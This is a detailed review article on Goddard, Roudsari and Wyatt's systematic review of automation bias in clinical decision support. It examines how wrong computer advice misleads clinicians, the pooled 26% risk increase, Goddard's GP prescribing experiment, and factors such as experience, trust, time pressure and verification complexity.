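# Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's review of automation bias in clinical decision support

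## What automation bias is and how the review studied it

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. In 2012 three health informatics researchers, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt, published a systematic review of it in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*. They gathered 74 studies of people working with computer advice and asked how often wrong advice misleads them, what makes this more or less likely, and what prevents it. Their main result, based on four of these studies, is that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (City University London, 2012), describes the review at greater length, including many details of the search.

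The review focused mainly on clinical decision support systems, which are software that gives a clinician advice, alerts or interpretations about a particular patient. One example is the software in many electrocardiogram (ECG) machines. An ECG is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and the software prints a suggested reading on the page, such as a rhythm disorder or a heart attack, before any doctor has looked at it. The doctor still has to read the tracing. A correct suggestion saves time and may catch something a tired doctor would miss, but when the suggestion is wrong, the doctor has to notice the error with an answer already on the page.

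Most studies in the review found that people performed better overall with decision support than without it. Automation bias is therefore a side effect of tools that usually help, which is partly why it is easy to overlook.

### Where the idea came from

The term "automation bias" comes from 1990s aviation research, much of it by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. Cockpits had filled with automatic monitoring systems, and it was unclear whether pilots still watched the instruments themselves. In *Automation*, the final report on a research agreement with NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka asked whether people are less vigilant in automated settings than in non-automated ones. Work on clinical decision support came later, as *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes.

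Mosier and colleagues defined automation bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...", a definition quoted in full in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software. A heuristic is a mental shortcut. Here, the person relies on the computer's answer instead of examining the information and thinking it through. Agreeing with a wrong computer is therefore not always automation bias. A doctor who studies the tracing carefully, misreads it, and happens to reach the same wrong diagnosis as the printout has made an ordinary mistake. This makes the bias hard to measure, because a count of wrong answers given after wrong advice will include some that people would have given anyway.

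The definition covers two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong. For example, in Southern (2009), one of the ECG studies in the review, doctors in training who saw an erroneous computer reading recommended urgent revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, more often than those who did not.

An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The standard clinical example is breast screening, where computer-aided detection software puts prompts on features of a mammogram that might be cancer, so that the reader is less likely to overlook them. A reader who misses a tumour because it has no prompt has made an omission error. In *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) studied cases in which the software had failed to detect a cancer, including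 some where it put its prompts elsewhere.

Dixon (2006), another study in the review, drew a related distinction between compliance, how people behave when a system signals that they should act, and reliance, how they behave when it signals that all is well. Too much compliance leads to commission errors and too much reliance to omission errors, so the same person can be prone to one kind of error and not the other.

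### Bias and complacency

Researchers had also been studying a similar problem, automation complacency, which is insufficient monitoring of an automated system, typically while attention is on other tasks. For example, a nurse who is preparing an infusion by hand might go ten minutes without checking another patient's monitor and miss that it has failed. Automation bias doesn't require a competing task. A doctor with only one ECG to read and plenty of time can still lean towards the computer's answer when making the decision.

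Researchers mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a single account. They argued that the two are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, and that attention is central to both. In complacency, manual tasks draw a person's attention away from the automated one. Psychologists had treated automation bias as a special case of decision bias, but Parasuraman and Manzey thought it also depended on attentional processes much like those behind complacency. On Goddard's reading of their account, people misplace their attention by either giving too much weight to the system's output or checking it too little.

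Their integrated model attributes complacency and bias to the interaction of the person, the situation and the automation. They concluded that both effects occur in experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which occurs in teams as well as individuals.

Alberdi (2009) objected that the term "over-reliance" may reflect a misunderstanding of what causes these errors. It implies that people trust the machine too much and that the remedy is training or new procedures, but several different mechanisms can produce behaviour that looks like over-reliance. The objection seems fair, especially for omission errors. Missing a tumour that the software did not mark doesn't show that someone was trusting the software, since people also miss tumours without it.

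Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt focused mainly on automation bias but also included studies of complacency, for two reasons. Complacency had no agreed definition, so any strict rule for excluding it would have been arbitrary. Both effects can also lead to the same errors of omission or commission (though commission errors belong more strictly to automation bias), so studies that report only the errors may mix the two. The reviewers then examined the two kinds of study separately.

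Including studies of complacency was probably right, given how unsettled the terms were. But a good part of the review's evidence, particularly on workload and on how people monitor very reliable systems, comes from complacency experiments in which participants did several tasks at once. Those findings may not apply to a doctor reading a single recommendation.

### Searching for an effect that studies seldom named

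The largest obstacle was that most studies reported automation bias only incidentally. A typical trial of decision support measures whether the tool improves accuracy on average. If doctors answer 100 cases, and the software leads them to correct 20 wrong answers and abandon 8 right ones, the trial reports a net gain of 12. The 8 cases of harm may still appear in the raw data or a secondary table, but someone searching titles and abstracts would see no sign of them. Goddard adds that clinical researchers had paid far more deliberate attention to the opposite problem, clinicians ignoring decision support.

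In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi used data from an independent UK trial of computer-aided detection (CAD) to study how incorrect output affects human decisions. Some of the analyses needed data the trial didn't provide, so the team ran two supplementary studies.

Between September 2009 and January 2010, the reviewers searched five databases: PubMed/MEDLINE, CINAHL (nursing and allied health), PsycInfo (psychology), IEEE Xplore (engineering) and Web of Science. They set no limit on publication date but included only papers in English, and in PubMed they filtered for randomised controlled trials and comparative studies.

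They built the search from four concepts:

- the technology, such as automation, clinical decision support or medical order entry
- human factors, such as behaviour and psychological processes
- task performance and error, such as medical errors, bias, or sensitivity and specificity
- automation bias by name, with near-synonyms such as complacency, over-reliance and automation dependence

One query combined the first three concepts and returned 12,322 records. The other combined the technology terms with the names for the bias and returned 1,499, about a ninth of the total across both.

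The review included only empirical studies of how people used automated decision support. The studies could come from any field, take place in a laboratory or at work, and involve anyone from complete novices to experts. Each also had to provide some way to judge whether people used the advice appropriately. Some compared people who received bad advice with a control group who received no advice. Others recorded answers before and after the advice, which reveals negative consultations, where a person changes a right answer to a wrong one after receiving advice. The review also accepted studies that tracked whether users became less accurate as the system did, or that recorded how often people checked the advice.

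Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt left out purely technical papers about building a system, studies of group decisions, and studies that reported only final results, such as patient outcomes, and not how people had used the advice. They also left out papers that compared people's performance with the software's. Comparing a radiologist with a program doesn't show what happens when the radiologist can see the program's answer. They read earlier reviews for leads but did not count them among the final studies.

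### From 13,821 papers to 74

The first search produced 14,457 records, and 13,821 remained after the reviewers removed duplicates. They cut these to 467 based on titles and abstracts, chose 119 to read in full, and kept 74.

| Source | Records found | Kept after titles and abstracts | Chosen for full reading | Final studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed/MEDLINE | 9,718 | 254 | 54 | 34 |
| CINAHL | 212 | 26 | 3 | 0 |
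| IEEE Xplore | 3,112 | 59 | 12 | 2 |
| PsycInfo | 65 | 41 | 19 | 10 |
| Web of Science | 714 | 87 | 31 | 18 |
| Citations in other papers | | | | 9 |
| Personal correspondence | | | | 1 |
| Total | 13,821 | 467 | 119 | 74 |

Yields varied widely between databases. PsycInfo supplied 10 usable studies from 65 records, while PubMed supplied 34 from nearly ten thousand. The ten studies in the last two rows before the total came from outside the database searches. The reviewers found nine by following citations and one, an account of a trial of a system for advising on chest pain, through personal correspondence. Enormous as the searches were, they missed more than an eighth of the final set, which is what one would expect if many relevant papers are hard to recognize as relevant. This also suggests that the reviewers missed some other papers entirely, most likely at the title-and-abstract stage,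 where they discarded about 97% of the records.

They did run a check on selection. One rater put together a sample of 100 abstracts that included 13 the rater had judged relevant, not all of them obviously so. A second rater, working from the same criteria, picked out 17: all 13 of those, plus 4 more. The raters therefore agreed on 96 abstracts, 13 that both accepted and 83 that both rejected. Since two people who reject most things will often agree by luck, Goddard used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

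κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who accepted 13% and 17% at random would agree about 74.4% of the time (0.13 × 0.17 + 0.87 × 0.83). With 96% raw agreement, kappa is (0.96 − 0.744) / (1 − 0.744), or 0.84, which counts as "almost perfect" on a widely used scale. The thesis gives the raw agreement as 87%, but this must be a slip, because only 96% produces the kappa reported beside it.

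A kappa of 0.84 shows good agreement, but only on the test sample. Relevant papers made up 13% of that sample and only about 0.5% of the real pool, and it is easier to stay alert when one abstract in eight is relevant. The second rater also found four papers that the first had passed over. It is unknown how many such papers were among the thousands of discarded records, or how many of them would have been included after a full reading.

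The reviewers then scored the papers they had read in full on internal validity (whether the design supports the finding), external validity (whether the finding applies elsewhere) and relevance to the review's questions. They dropped three papers as irrelevant but set no pass mark, following methodological advice that strict cut-offs can skew a review's results. The set of 74 therefore includes weak studies as well as strong ones. For the calculation behind the 26% figure, however, the reviewers picked studies with high scores and similar methods.

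### What the 74 studies were

Thirty of the studies came from healthcare and 26 from aviation. Six concerned human-computer interaction in general, three were military, and seven fell into other fields. (These totals, which are the ones in the thesis, add up to 72. Adding up the same table period by period gives 31 for healthcare and 27 for aviation, which accounts for the missing two.)

The largest group of healthcare studies, 14 in all, dealt with computer-aided detection in medical images. These studies usually report sensitivity, the share of real abnormalities that readers catch, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that they correctly clear. Omission errors lower sensitivity and commission errors lower specificity, so researchers could often distinguish the two kinds of error even when they had not set out to study automation bias. The next largest group dealt with ECG reading.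 Two studies tested general diagnostic systems, which suggest possible diseases from a patient's findings, and a few covered narrower tasks such as judging skin lesions or identifying antibodies in blood.

Researchers had examined automation bias most explicitly in aviation, where cockpit aids tend to be visual and to interrupt the pilot with an alert. Much of the clinical software instead offered text that a doctor could consult or ignore. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt cite this variety in systems, along with differences in experimental design, as reasons why rates of over-reliance are hard to compare across studies.

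The reviewed studies were published between 1993 and 2009, so all of the software predates the current generation of AI. Few of the healthcare studies stated how reliable their system was. This is a serious gap because a system's accuracy presumably affects how readily people believe it, and a doctor who follows a program that is right 95% of the time is behaving quite differently from one who follows a program that is right half the time.

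## How often wrong advice misled clinicians

In Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's review, clinicians who received wrong advice were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than those who received no advice, based on a risk ratio pooled from four studies with a comparison group. Four other studies reported negative consultations, in which clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice. Goddard then ran an experiment with general practitioners (GPs) designed to count these changes.

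### The four studies behind the 26%

Three of the four pooled studies concern ECGs. Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995), in *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions*, gave 40 primary care doctors ten short case descriptions, each with an ECG. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, also got a computer-generated report on each ECG. Doctors with the reports agreed more often with the original clinical diagnosis and spent 15 seconds (a quarter) less on each ECG. But they were also more likely to give the report's diagnosis when it was wrong.

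Tsai (2003) had 30 physicians read ECGs with or without the computer's interpretation. When the interpretation was wrong, the physicians agreed with it more often if they had seen it.

In Southern's trial, *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 residents (doctors in specialist training) at teaching conferences each drew a handout from a concealed stack. Every handout showed the same ECG, but some included an incorrect computer reading of acute ischaemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The residents interpreted the ECG and chose a treatment.

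The remaining study, *A Comparison of Medication Administrations Errors Using CPOE Orders vs. Handwritten Orders* (Sowan, Gaffoor and colleagues, 2006), tested how well nurses caught medication errors in drug infusions for children. It compared their performance when working from orders a doctor had entered on a computer (computerised physician order entry, or CPOE) and from handwritten orders.

| Study | Wrong with computer output | Wrong without | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Weight |
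|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson and colleagues | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.51) | 43.4% |
| Tsai | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 1.19 (0.96 to 1.48) | 34.0% |
| Sowan and colleagues | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 1.31 (0.92 to 1.87) | 12.8% |
| Southern | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 1.57 (1.05 to 2.37) | 9.8% |
| Total | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) | 100% |

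Dividing the two totals gives 1.28. The reviewers' figure is slightly lower because they calculated a ratio for each study and then averaged the four, giving more weight to the more precise ratios. Hillson's study has the most weight despite having the fewest decisions, because errors were so common in it, even without the reports, that its ratio could vary little by chance.

The 26% is a relative increase. The error rate rose by about 12 percentage points, from 42% to 54%, so about 42 of every 100 decisions made with wrong advice would probably have been wrong anyway. The increase applies only when the advice is wrong. If a program gives wrong advice in 10 of every 100 cases, the wrong advice adds about 1.2 errors, and the program may prevent many more than that in the other 90.

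The ratio of 1.26 also depends heavily on how hard the task is, so there is little reason to expect it to hold for other tasks. Hillson's doctors got 70% of these cases wrong without the reports, so even if they had got every case wrong with them, the ratio would have been only about 1.4. On an easier task, where people get 5% of cases wrong unaided, the same 12-point rise would more than triple the error rate.

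### Problems with the pooled figure

Sowan's 2006 study probably doesn't belong in the calculation. *Impact of computerized orders for pediatric continuous drug infusions* (Sowan, Gaffoor and colleagues, 2010), a later paper by much of the same team, describes a task in which nurses checked an infusion pump's settings against an order. The errors were in the settings, and the nurses needed the order to find them. If the 2006 study used the same task, as seems likely, a nurse who missed an error was not following wrong advice, though she may have been less vigilant with a typed order than with a handwritten one.

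Without the study, the other three still give a ratio of 1.26, with an almost unchanged interval of 1.10 to 1.44. However, the result then covers only doctors reading ECGs with a printed interpretation beside the tracing.

The pooled table appears to count each of the 105 residents in Southern's trial twice, once for reading the ECG and once for choosing a treatment, because it lists 210 decisions. The published percentages fit this explanation. They imply that, of the 56 residents who had the computer reading, 28 saw ischaemia and 17 recommended revascularisation, which adds up to the table's 45 errors. For the 49 residents without it, the implied figures are 20 and 5, which add up to the table's 25.

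Combining the two outcomes hides a difference between them. The computer reading had no significant effect on how residents interpreted the ECG, but it raised the share who recommended revascularisation from 10% to 30%. Among residents who had read the tracing as ischaemia, 54% of those with the computer reading recommended the procedure, compared with 25% of those without it. Seeing the diagnosis in print apparently made them readier to act on it. The paper concludes that studies which look only at interpretations will underestimate the harm. If that is right, the pooled figure may understate the effect on patients.

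Repeated decisions by the same person are a more technical worry. The calculation treats all 834 decisions as independent, but Tsai's 360 came from 30 physicians, about 12 each, and Hillson's 120 from 40 doctors, or three each. A doctor who trusts the printout on one tracing will probably trust it on the next, so 12 answers from one doctor carry less information than single answers from 12 doctors. Ignoring this usually makes an interval too narrow. (It can have the opposite effect where each person works under both conditions, as the nurses did in Sowan's 2010 experiment.)

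The standard correction multiplies a study's variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between them. Nobody reports ρ for these studies, so I assumed a fairly high value of 0.3. The interval for the three ECG studies then widens to roughly 1.1 to 1.6, which still excludes a ratio of 1 (no effect), so the main finding probably holds.

The small number of ECGs seems a more serious limitation. Southern used only one, and Hillson's counts suggest three with erroneous reports. Computer errors range from plausible to absurd, and so few tracings can't show how doctors respond to that whole range.

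The intervals for Tsai and Sowan include 1, so neither study would be convincing alone. All four ratios are on the same side of 1. A test for differences between the studies found none beyond chance, but with only four studies it would miss all but large differences. Four studies are also too few to detect publication bias, the tendency for studies that find an effect to be published more often than those that don't.

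Later evidence supports the finding that wrong advice makes clinicians less accurate more strongly than it supports the size of the effect. *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, a 2017 experiment on reading ECGs, found that a single correct proposal raised accuracy and a single incorrect one substantially reduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment in which inexperienced radiologists' ratings were correct 79.7% of the time normally and 19.8% of the time when the AI suggestion was wrong. That drop is far larger than any in the pooled studies.

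There is also some evidence from ordinary practice. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined 988 primary care patients in a Swedish region whose ECG software had diagnosed one of these two heart rhythm disorders. The software was wrong for 89 patients. Doctors didn't correct 36 of these errors, and as a result 12 patients received anticoagulants (drugs that reduce clotting but raise the risk of bleeding) that they should not have had. The study relied on patient records and had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of the 36 patients doctors would have misdiagnosed without the software.

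### When right answers turn wrong

Negative consultations largely leave out the errors that people would have made anyway. If a doctor had written down the right diagnosis a minute before seeing the computer's wrong one, the computer is the likely culprit. The four studies that the review found reported these rates:

| Study | Right to wrong, share of all cases | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman (1999) | 6% | 12% of cases improved |
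| Westbrook (2005) | 7% | Correct answers rose from 29% to 50% |
| Berner (2003) | 8% (21 of 272) | |
| McKibbon (2006) | 11% | |

What counted as advice differed between the systems. McKibbon's physicians answered simulated clinical questions using electronic information resources they chose themselves. Berner, Maisiak and colleagues (2003), in *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses*, had 70 residents work through four difficult cases with Quick Medical Reference, a general diagnostic program. The residents listed up to 20 possible diagnoses, used the program however they liked, and then revised the list. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere on the list. A negative consultation here means a resident dropped the right diagnosis from the list, which is a milder failure than treating a patient for the wrong disease.

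None of the four studies had a suitable control group. Researchers compared people's answers before and after the advice, and most were mainly interested in whether the system helped. But people also change their answers when they look at a case again without advice, sometimes for the worse. To measure how often this happens, researchers would need a second group that answers twice with no advice in between. Without one, the reviewers could not pool these studies as they had the others.

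The advice need not even have been wrong. Berner and colleagues pointed out that Friedman's participants might have been misled by the program, or might have overlooked or misunderstood accurate output. (In their own study, the changes residents made depended on whether the correct diagnosis appeared among the program's top ten.)

These considerations suggest that the rates overestimate the harm from wrong advice, but there are also reasons to think they underestimate it. Asking clinicians for an answer before they see the advice can anchor them to that answer, and Berner's residents were strongly anchored to their initial diagnoses. A doctor who is handed an ECG with an interpretation already printed on it has no such anchor. The count of negative consultations also leaves out anyone who was undecided or mistaken at the start but might have reached the right answer without the advice.

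### Goddard's experiment with general practitioners

Few healthcare studies had stated their system's accuracy, so Goddard built a simulated prescribing aid that was right 70% of the time. The figure came from an aviation study, which suggested that users become more wary below this level of accuracy and the bias disappears.

Twenty-six UK GPs each worked through 20 written cases online, ten of medium difficulty and ten hard. Goddard told them to take the diagnosis as correct. For each case, they typed a prescription, rated their confidence in it, saw the program's advice on a separate page, and could then change their answer. The program gave wrong advice in six cases, three at each level of difficulty, which it selected at random. In one case, a young man had an infected swelling at the elbow and needed an antibiotic. The wrong advice was to prescribe a painkiller such as ibuprofen, which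 would leave the infection untreated.

Goddard had aimed to recruit 72 participants and put half of them under time pressure, but only one person responded to the first round of invitations, so Goddard dropped the time-pressure comparison. A mailing company then emailed 3,005 GPs, of whom 119 opened the message and 23 (0.8%) clicked through. Contacts also circulated the invitation, and 34 people registered, of whom 26 finished. GPs who volunteer for a study of prescribing software may well be more interested in such software than their colleagues are.

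The advice helped overall. Correct answers rose from 262 of 520 (50.4%) to 303 (58.3%):

| | Right after advice | Wrong after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right before advice | 235 | 27 |
| Wrong before advice | 68 | 190 |

After seeing the program's advice, GPs changed 68 answers from wrong to right and 27 from right to wrong, a net gain of 41 correct answers. Fifteen of the 26 GPs made at least one change from right to wrong. Because each GP saw both right and wrong advice, assigned at random, the experiment has a partial control that the earlier four lacked. GPs made significantly more changes from right to wrong when the advice was wrong, which second thoughts alone would not explain.

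The marking is a weakness because the answers were free text, and Goddard sometimes decided how to mark an incomplete first answer by looking at the second. If a GP first named the right drug without a dose, that answer counted as right if the GP then adopted a wrong dose from the program, and as wrong if the GP then added the correct dose. This rule makes sense for showing the direction of a change, but it will have increased the number of changes in both directions. Three outside experts who marked a sample of first answers reached 85% agreement.

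### Five per cent, 17 per cent or a third

How common were the 27 harmful changes? The answer depends on what one divides by.

| Divided by | Number of cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 520 | 5.2% |
| Cases with wrong advice | 156 | 17.3% |
| Cases where a right first answer met wrong advice | about 79 (estimate) | about 34% |

The 5.2% is the figure to compare with the 6% to 11% in the earlier studies, and it measures how often this program misled GPs across all cases. But in 364 of the 520 cases the advice was right and could hardly have misled anyone. Excluding those cases raises the figure to 17.3%. The remaining cases still include some where the GP's first answer was already wrong, so the advice could not have changed a right answer to a wrong one.

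The last row is an estimate. It assumes that right first answers were spread evenly, which is reasonable because assignment was random. About 79 of the 156 wrong-advice cases would then have begun with a right answer. On that assumption, GPs who had the right answer gave it up about a third of the time when the program contradicted it. This rate matters most for judging whether doctors will catch the program's mistakes.

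By the same method, GPs received correct advice after a wrong first answer in an estimated 181 cases, and they corrected 68 of these, or 38%. So they took good advice only slightly more readily than bad. Goddard reached a similar conclusion from the 95 changes that altered whether an answer was right. Of these, 28% were harmful, which is not distinguishable from the 30% expected if GPs could not tell good advice from bad. With so few changes, this comparison could easily have missed a modest ability to tell the difference.

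Rates per case also depend on how accurate the program is. If it had been right 90% of the time and the GPs had behaved the same way, about 9 answers would have gone from right to wrong, or 1.7% of all cases. Goddard suggested that the GPs' rate was slightly lower than in the earlier studies partly because the GPs faced fewer distractions. A difference in accuracy could also produce this gap, and the earlier studies did not report how accurate their programs were.

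The size of the loss also depends on how often clinicians were right unaided. In Westbrook's study, only 29% of answers were right to begin with, so the 7% of cases that went from right to wrong made up about a quarter of the right answers.

### Trust, confidence, difficulty and experience

General trust in decision support made no difference to how often GPs changed their answers, but the 18 GPs who trusted this particular program changed more answers than the 8 who did not. Goddard asked about trust in the program after the last case, so GPs may have reported more trust because they had found themselves following its advice.

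GPs were less confident in the answers they later changed, averaging 3.76 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.5 for the answers they kept. Hard cases lowered both accuracy and confidence but did not significantly increase the number of changes, whether harmful or not.

GPs with more years in practice changed fewer answers (a correlation of −0.61), but they were no more accurate than other GPs, either before or after the advice. They may have rejected good advice as well as bad. How often a GP normally used decision support had no detectable effect.

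Most of these results concern changes of any kind, including helpful ones. GPs who trusted the program more had a higher rate of harmful changes, as did less experienced GPs, but neither difference was statistically significant. Goddard gives a one-sided p-value of 0.07 for each, and the more usual two-sided value is about 0.14. With 27 harmful changes to divide between groups, the experiment could have detected only large differences.

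Four GPs said afterwards that they had found the advice unreliable, but all four had changed some answers because of it. Two of them had changed right answers to wrong ones.

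## What makes people more likely to follow wrong advice

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt listed several factors that seemed to make automation bias more or less likely. The user factors were experience, trust in the system, self-confidence and thinking style, and the situational factors were workload, task difficulty, time pressure and the system's reliability. The reviewers called these "mediators", although statisticians would call most of them moderators. They had only a few studies of each, often from different fields, and did not pool the results. Later experiments support the role of experience but conflict on difficulty and time pressure. They also suggest that how hard the advice is to check matters, a factor the reviewers did not list.

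### Experience

Eight studies in the review looked at experience, and most suggested that people who know a task less well follow wrong advice more often. In Dreiseitl (2005), for example, less experienced doctors were more likely to change their diagnosis of a skin lesion when it differed from the software's. But beginners also have more to gain from advice. In one study of computer-aided detection, the inexperienced users improved the most. In another, Walsham (2008), a less experienced reader became more confident with the software but no more accurate.

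The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of experience directly. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the AI, making the first ten suggestions correct so that the system would seem credible and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

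| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right about twice as often as the others, but they still got more than half of these cases wrong. The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so a test with a reliable system would not have shown this difference. The drop in accuracy with wrong suggestions overstates the harm, because right suggestions presumably raised accuracy above what the radiologists would have achieved alone. The simulated AI was also wrong far more often than systems in clinical use.

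Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a similar pattern among 28 pathology specialists. The specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate beside each image. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the AI:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

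A pathologist who first said 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would have a reliance score of 0.5. The average score was 0.51. Scores fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience, from under 5 years to over 15, though only two participants had under 5 years' experience.

In Goddard's experiment, GPs with more years in practice changed fewer answers in response to advice but were no more accurate, so relying less on the advice did not mean they judged it better.

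Experience with a particular system may have the opposite effect to experience with the task. In Bailey (2005), a study of complacency, people monitored a system less well as they became familiar with it. Someone who has seen a program give hundreds of right answers has good reason to expect another. Ho (2005) found that older people made more errors with medication management systems, but the reviewers thought differences in experience might explain this.

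### Trust, confidence and thinking style

The psychologists John Lee and Neville Moray described reliance on automation as a trade-off between trust in the system and self-confidence. Three experiments in the review, all of which gave people several tasks at once, found results that fit this account, with people relying less on the system when they were more confident in their own decisions. The doctors in Dreiseitl's study also accepted the software's diagnosis more readily when they were unsure of their own.

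Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt suggested that trust might be the strongest driver of over-reliance, but they based this largely on how many studies had examined trust, which does not show how large its effect is. Trust causes harm only when it exceeds what the system's accuracy justifies.

People may trust automated aids too much from the start. Dzindolet (2003) found that people were predisposed to favour an automated aid over a human one, and Madhavan (2007) found that they relied more on a system presented as an expert than on one presented as a novice. Yet *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when it was labelled as coming from a human expert as when it was labelled as coming from an AI. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to take advice.

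The pathology study weakly supports the role of self-confidence. Each extra point of confidence in the first estimate, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.03 less reliance on the AI, a result of borderline statistical significance. Confidence in the final, AI-assisted estimate was associated with more reliance (0.08 per point). Rosbach and colleagues suggest that this confidence may increase reliance, but people may also feel surer of an answer because they have moved it closer to the AI's.

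There is less evidence on thinking style. The reviewers thought that people who decide from very little information, such as a single cue, might be more prone to automation bias than people who weigh everything for and against. Other studies examined "complacency potential", a person's general readiness to leave automation unchecked. In Prinzel (2005), people with high complacency potential reported a heavier workload and monitored the system less well.

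### Workload, difficulty and time pressure

The common explanation for the effects of workload, difficulty and time pressure is that all three strain attention. A person with too much to do saves effort by accepting the computer's answer.

Several complacency experiments fit this explanation, but Xu (2007), an aviation study, found the reverse. Participants performed better on harder trials, apparently because the difficulty made them less complacent, so they inspected the data more closely.

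A 2025 paper, *Transparent systems, opaque results*, describes two opposing effects that could explain such conflicts. People who find a task hard may rely more on automation, even when they would do better alone. But automation also makes more mistakes on hard cases, and people who notice the mistakes may trust it less. Which effect is larger would depend on how obvious the mistakes are.

Findings on time pressure conflict too. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time pressure increased dependence on automation and another in which it reduced that dependence. In their own experiment, the pathologists faced a ten-second countdown on half the images. Average reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

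The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one form of DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumour cells. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), a wrong AI estimate led a pathologist to change a correct answer to an incorrect one, 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without. The errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the true value compared with 19.4 without it.

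This difference in severity could easily be due to chance. The errors varied widely within each set of 19, and a rough calculation from the published figures gives the 8-point gap a standard error of about 6 points. Like the earlier studies of negative consultations, this one had no control group, so the AI may not have caused all 38 changes. Time pressure probably made the pathologists give the AI's estimate more weight, but the study doesn't show that the pressure made them wrong more often.

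The AI brought the pathologists' estimates closer to the truth on average. At the 25% threshold, though, they followed it from a right answer to a wrong one 38 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 29 times.

### How reliable the system is

In several complacency studies, people monitored a system less closely when it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and so missed its occasional failures. A less reliable system could keep them more alert, though Madhavan (2007) put the limit at about 70% accuracy, the level Goddard used.

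This is rarely a reason to prefer a worse system. If a program is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases and its users catch half of the mistakes, 5 remain. A program that is wrong once in 100 cases leaves at most 1, even if its users catch nothing. But human checking adds very little protection in the second case, so anyone who counts on it to catch the rare failure will probably be disappointed.

### How hard the advice is to check

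Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies, six of them in healthcare, and found automation bias both when people had a single task and when they had several at once. Many human factors researchers had thought it occurred only with several tasks. The single tasks in which it occurred typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and had high verification complexity, meaning it was hard to check whether the automation was right.

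Verification complexity, or how hard advice is to check, is fairly low for a drug interaction alert, because a doctor can look up the two drugs, and higher for a suggested ECG diagnosis, because checking it means reading the tracing again. Multitasking may matter because the work of checking adds up across tasks. If so, a doctor with one difficult ECG and a pilot watching several simple instruments could be equally prone to automation bias.

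Some of a tool's errors are harder to catch than others. A radiologist can check a prompt on a mammogram by looking at the marked area, but has to search the whole image to find a cancer the software missed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers whose results fit this explanation. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases without AI.

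Verification complexity explains some puzzling results, but the evidence for it is indirect. Lyell and Coiera compared tasks from different studies that also differed in other ways, and few of those studies had used a control group to test whether the bias was statistically significant.

### The electronic prescribing experiment

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, ran an experiment on prescribing software in which they varied task complexity, among other things. In nine patient scenarios, 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribed from a list of medicines that included one dangerous choice. Three scenarios had correct alerts, three had faulty ones and three had none. The faulty software failed to flag the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one instead.

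The researchers told the students that alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the drug reference built into the software.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Faulty software made the students about 1.6 times as likely to miss the danger and almost nine times as likely to leave out the safe medicine. The second ratio is so large mainly because students rarely left out that medicine without an alert.

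The 77.8% may be partly due to the false alert. A student who accepted it may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking, so the experiment can't show how many dangers people miss when software gives no alert.

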